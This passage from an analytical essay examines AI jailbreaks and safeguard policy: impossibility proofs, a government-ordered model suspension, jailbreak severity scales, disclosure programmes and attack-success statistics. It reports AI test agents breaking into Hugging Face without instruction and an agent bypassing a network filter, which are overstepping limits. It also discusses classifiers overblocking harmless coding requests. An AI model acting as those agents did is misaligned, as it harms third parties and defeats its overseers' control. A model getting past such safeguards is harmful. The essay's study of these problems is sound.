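The proof goes wrong when it moves from a statement the checker can't verify to a prompt that gets past the guardrails. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can recognise a request for a bomb recipe without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The prompt in the proof also comes from the set the policy already blocks. A system that refuses every prompt has a single, finite rule and no jailbreaks, so a valid theorem must require that harmless prompts get through. Vassilev's theorem lacks this condition, which Ball and colleagues include.

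Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. He is right that nobody could test all of these prompts, as a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. But it doesn't follow that some harmful prompt must get through, just as it doesn't follow that AES can be broken because nobody has tried all 2¹²⁸ keys.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that developers keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until finding a jailbreak takes more resources than attackers have. He adds that his proof doesn't include a method for finding jailbreaks, and that updating the rules makes them harder to find.

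*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a narrower claim about the programs an AI agent tries to run. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. Under the paper's definitions, no algorithm can be both, and no finite list of forbidden programs can be sound. A guardrail can still be sound if it blocks some harmless programs too. For example, a guardrail that permits only a short list of programs known to be harmless would be sound, but it would block every other harmless program. Anthropic's safety margin is a much milder form of this overblocking.

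None of these results rules out much stronger safeguards. Cryptography also has an attack that always works, brute force, but a longer key vastly increases the computation the attack needs while adding almost no work for users. Nobody seems to have found a comparable method for AI safeguards, one that makes jailbreaks vastly harder while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. The lack of such a method matters more for the prospects of a successor than whether a perfect safeguard can exist.

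### Hosted models and released weights

Once a developer has a fix, AI safeguards are much easier to update than cards and radios if the model runs on servers the developer controls. A new classifier protects all users as soon as the developer switches it on, so in the renewal model the update reaches 100% of devices at once. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 for everyone on the day of a government order in June 2026 and restored it 19 days later with a new classifier. Users also can't request the old classifier, whereas an attacker could request an RC4 ticket from a Windows server.

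However, the update protects only that developer's model. FAR.AI points out that someone whose request one model refuses can try another. Card fraud similarly moved to shops that still read the magnetic stripe. One developer's quick fix may therefore do little to reduce total harm if another equally capable model has weak safeguards.

A developer can also weaken a hosted safeguard overnight, perhaps because customers complain about refusals, and outsiders may not notice, whereas published encryption standards don't change that way. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Anthropic warned in November 2026, Kumari adds, that tests with single prompts may miss problems that appear only as a conversation develops. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI models for developers, launched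 a public tracker in December partly because so much test data stays private. Outside testers would have to repeat their work after every important update, so a testing requirement may matter more for AI safeguards than for ciphers.

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer's filters and account checks don't apply to those copies. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, notes that people can also download capable models with the built-in refusals already removed. A company that hosts a released model can add its own filters, but each host then controls its own default, as each website owner did with RC4.

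Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. Travel cards expire and routers eventually break, but a file doesn't wear out. People may move to newer models, so the old model's share of use will probably fall. As with SSL 3, that share is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker needs only one copy of the model.

Built-in protection therefore matters most for these models, and it varies widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models with released weights were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker. One test covered prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the AI reads. This differs from a jailbreak, but it also tests whether a model resists manipulation. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon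 and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has released weights. Demonstrating an attack on a model with released weights can lead its developer to improve the next release, but anyone who wants to misuse the old one can keep it.

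## What has followed demonstrations against AI safeguards

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic deployed a fix less than three weeks later. No other break of an AI safeguard seems to have had such a fast and visible effect. But the report that prompted the order reached the government privately, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic.

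### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Everyone else could use Fable 5. In the month before the release, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

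| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president issues an executive order on AI innovation and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

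According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

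The government didn't explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, so it is an unlikely source of a hostile report.

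By the grades of evidence used here, this was a working break but not a public demonstration. The researchers carried out the attack, but nobody showed it openly, and outsiders still can't repeat it. The public saw only the government's response. American railways left their brake link unchanged after similar private reports, but the Amazon report had a different effect because it reached an authority willing and able to act at once. The case is therefore better evidence for the effect of compulsion than for that of publicity.

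The government has said little about its reasons. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the concern is national security, since a jailbroken model could give the wrong people offensive cyber capabilities. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits and Safeguards* reports, but he didn't say what the analysis had found.

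CAISI, the department's testing centre, tested both the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order and the fixed version. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Neither CAISI nor Amazon seems to have published its own account.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company calls the finding a borderline case within its safety margin of probably harmless requests.

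That description does not fit well with Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block. In a companion post, Anthropic classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", while the safety margin overlaps mainly with a low-risk category. By that list, the exploit code seems to lie beyond the margin, however easy it was to get elsewhere.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a check of this figure. The figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier stops an attacker who keeps trying. If one in 100 independent attempts succeeded, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and that its monitoring could catch repeated attempts.

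When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If that account is right, the fix did very little to hinder attackers. The fix also made Fable 5 worse for programmers, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. If the account is wrong and the jailbreak was serious, the fix may have mattered a great deal, but then the 99% figure comes from a company that had misjudged the problem.

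A wide safety margin also makes a model harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 even before the suspension, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. It did one or the other with every prompt in ProgramBench, a programming test.

Anthropic has loosened other restrictions on Fable 5 without anyone breaking them. On 10 June it dropped a policy that covertly limited the model's use for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained its biology classifier in August to block far fewer harmless requests. So a developer that tightens a safeguard after a break may later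 loosen it.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic said the episode had made clear that the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

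- **Capability gain**: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth**: how many distinct targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

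The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no fix is expected soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have produced a large capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner now detects it.

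The Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0 under this method, since Anthropic says that every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted, has thus helped write a scale on which the reason for the restriction counts for little. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and others can check the central claim by giving the same task to other models. If the government had had such a scale in June, it could have asked for that test before it acted.

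One problem with the draft, though, is that a jailbreak's rating can fall without anybody fixing anything. Suppose a jailbreak of the best model is CJS-3 in January, and by December three rivals offer the same abilities with weak safeguards. The January jailbreak now adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere, so its rating drops, although attackers are better off than before. Each developer could truthfully say that a break of its own model makes hardly any difference. The scale is a sensible guide to which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor measure of whether the public is getting safer.

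Publishing a jailbreak also raises its severity rating. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This is reasonable, because more attackers can use a published technique, but it means a researcher who finds the developer too slow can raise a jailbreak's rating by posting it online.

In early November the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's proposal "strikingly similar", though the publication couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four axes similar to Anthropic's. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one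 with no safeguards. A 0 means a developer should handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless.

Nobody seems to have adopted either scale by December 2026, although Anthropic has proposed using CJS to decide how quickly it responds. The Forum advised against relying on version 1.0 while it collected comments until 21 December. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

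The industry had therefore moved from a break to a published draft in about five months, which is quick for a shared document. Several groups had already been trying to measure the problem. Eight months before the Fable 5 case, researchers had released a benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks, described in the *Jailbreak v0.5 Whitepaper* (2025). In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had described an emerging consensus on when a model's cyber abilities become dangerous. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN expanded its own jailbreak score in March. The June order probably sped up work on a common scale, and Anthropic more or less says so.

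### Attack times, and who deserves the credit

The best-known evidence that AI models are getting harder to break comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one.

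The 42-fold difference is too large to attribute to one tester's poor performance, and it shows that developers can make jailbreaks take much more effort even if they can't rule them out. But seven hours is still less than a working day, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The time also depends on who is attacking and which techniques they know.

Public breaks probably don't deserve much of the credit for better safeguards. AISI shares its findings with developers privately, so its attacks improve safeguards without a public demonstration. Before Fable 5's launch, AISI, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. By then, Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff because the underlying model was unusually good at hacking. A public break of Fable 5 couldn't have prompted that increase, since Fable 5 wasn't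 out yet.

FAR.AI's comparison of four models gives a better test. On Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak limited to cyberattacks cost $24. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. All four developers could have read the same forums, but only two had defences against these techniques, so publication can't explain the difference. FAR.AI attributes the stronger safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

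Publishing attacks may still be necessary, because a developer that wants to defend its model needs examples, and published ones are free. But a published technique seems to have about as little effect on a developer that doesn't invest in defenses as Wiener's 1993 paper had on the banks.

Even the strong results have limits. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone has since used one to get the model to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 13% for Astra and 44% for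 Neon.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several developers' models, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argue that researchers who find a jailbreak have poor options for disclosing it. The table shows the situation they described in August 2026.

| Developer | How outsiders can report a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy covers even flaws it has fixed |
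| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Fable 5 | No payment, one model only |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Secrecy covers all prompts and findings |
| Google | Buttons and forms inside the product | No way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No guarantee of an answer |
| Meta | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | No official route |

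Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

Researchers who join the bounty programmes have to sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date, whereas coordinated disclosure of software flaws normally ends in publication. The agreements also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign can stay silent or publish on social media, where criminals may see the jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

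Google defends its approach by saying that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims are plausible. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique within three weeks, but FAR.AI itself says that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of work. Google's point is also a weak argument against a reporting channel, because a developer has more reason to hear about a problem early if the repair takes a long time.

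Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer that documents a risk may help a future plaintiff prove negligence. An unread report can't become evidence that the company knew. With bank cards, liability made shops buy new terminals because the rule set out in advance who would pay and what they could do to avoid it. If companies have to pay only for dangers they knew about, it may be cheapest for them to avoid finding out.

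They ask developers for four things now:

1. Non-disclosure agreements that allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and to warn governments and other developers.
2. A published rubric for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
3. Reporting channels that stay open all year and cover every serious kind of harm.
4. Regular sharing of jailbreaks and fixes between developers.

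As a later step, they would like an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes take. CERT/CC has done much of this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

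A clearinghouse should be easier to run for AI models than for most shared standards. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so fewer people have to keep a flaw secret, and developers can update hosted models at once. Delaying disclosure by weeks might therefore be enough, whereas radios need years. The delay doesn't help with released weights, because nobody can recall them.

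### After the break-in at Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker had told them to, whereas a jailbreak involves a person who wants forbidden help. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This was an incident rather than a demonstration, and the safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test environment. It is a useful comparison because it caused real unauthorised access and became public within days.

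| Response | Date in 2026 | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | 18 August | Probable |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | September | Direct |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | September | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses more training and use of its best models | September | Mainly later incidents |
| Six technology companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | Unclear |
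| US trade regulator confirms that it is investigating AI developers | 30 September | None at the start |

Hawley's inquiry has the clearest link to the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in is its subject. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause alongside the company's rewrite of its safety rules after the break-in. But OpenAI had also warned on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical level for cyber abilities, which was itself a reason for caution. The company resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August.

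The trade regulator's investigation also followed the demonstrations without being caused by them. Axios reports that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. OpenAI's longer pause in September came after an agent bypassed a network filter during training. The White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

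There's no sign yet of a law that cites the break-in. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, refers more generally to "one disclosure after another of models behaving dangerously" and a string of near misses. It treats these incidents as a pattern in which no single one is decisive. Under the proposal, government agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

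A break-in at another company led to pauses, an inquiry and perhaps some promises, while a private report of a jailbreak that had harmed nobody led to the removal of a leading model from the market within days. The difference probably has more to do with the powers people used than with how serious the events were. In June the government issued an order, but after July it mostly asked questions, and OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and for how long.

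### Will demonstrations speed up standards?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide the most direct evidence that breaks improve practice. They compare two Anthropic reporting programmes, an open one for cyber jailbreaks and a secretive one for jailbreaks that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 order. Comparing programmes within one company is useful because it holds budget and culture fixed.

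Another possible explanation is that a leaked recipe for a weapon may justify more secrecy than a vulnerability exposed by a jailbreak, because software makers can patch the vulnerability but no patch can protect people from the recipe. The pressure also came from an order that had shut down a flagship product, and a paper or a conference talk would hardly have exerted as much.

iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes publishing test results will start a "race to the top". Gray Swan has a commercial interest in people taking such results seriously. FAR.AI's results are a reason to doubt that a race will start, since two large developers had left their models open to techniques anyone could look up. But those developers had not yet faced a public ranking. Naming the product got quick fixes from RapidSSL and the Jeep's maker, and a ranking names every product at once.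 Companies choosing a model to build on could also use the ranking as they use other test scores. The tracker dates only from December, so it's too early to tell whether it will have this effect.

FAR.AI has turned its attacks into a proposed standard. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. At least one developer already defends against each attack, so others can't claim that a fix would need a scientific breakthrough. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, which would give developers a reason to comply that a jailbreak alone doesn't provide. The list can only contain known attacks, and FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

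Anthropic made the main argument against reacting strongly to each break. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the whole industry did it. Every current safeguard has such weaknesses, so a recall rule would punish whichever developer happened to be tested. It could also make developers less willing to allow outside testing.

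The argument is self-interested but largely right about narrow jailbreaks. It applies much less to a universal jailbreak that gives real help with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Others doubt that stronger safeguards are possible, for the reasons given earlier, but AISI's attack times and FAR.AI's price differences are evidence against the pessimistic version of that view. A more practical doubt is whether demonstrations lead to binding changes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Missing those deadlines had consequences, as did missing the browser makers' dates for SHA-1.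 The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The hazard levels in the November proposal would address the first of those gaps. Agencies would have six months to publish them, after testing them against real incidents. A jailbreak could then show that a model lacked the safeguards required at its level, much as California's tests gave its Secretary of State grounds to withdraw approval from voting machines. There was no such threshold for judging the Amazon report, so Anthropic and the government had to settle how serious it was while the model was offline.
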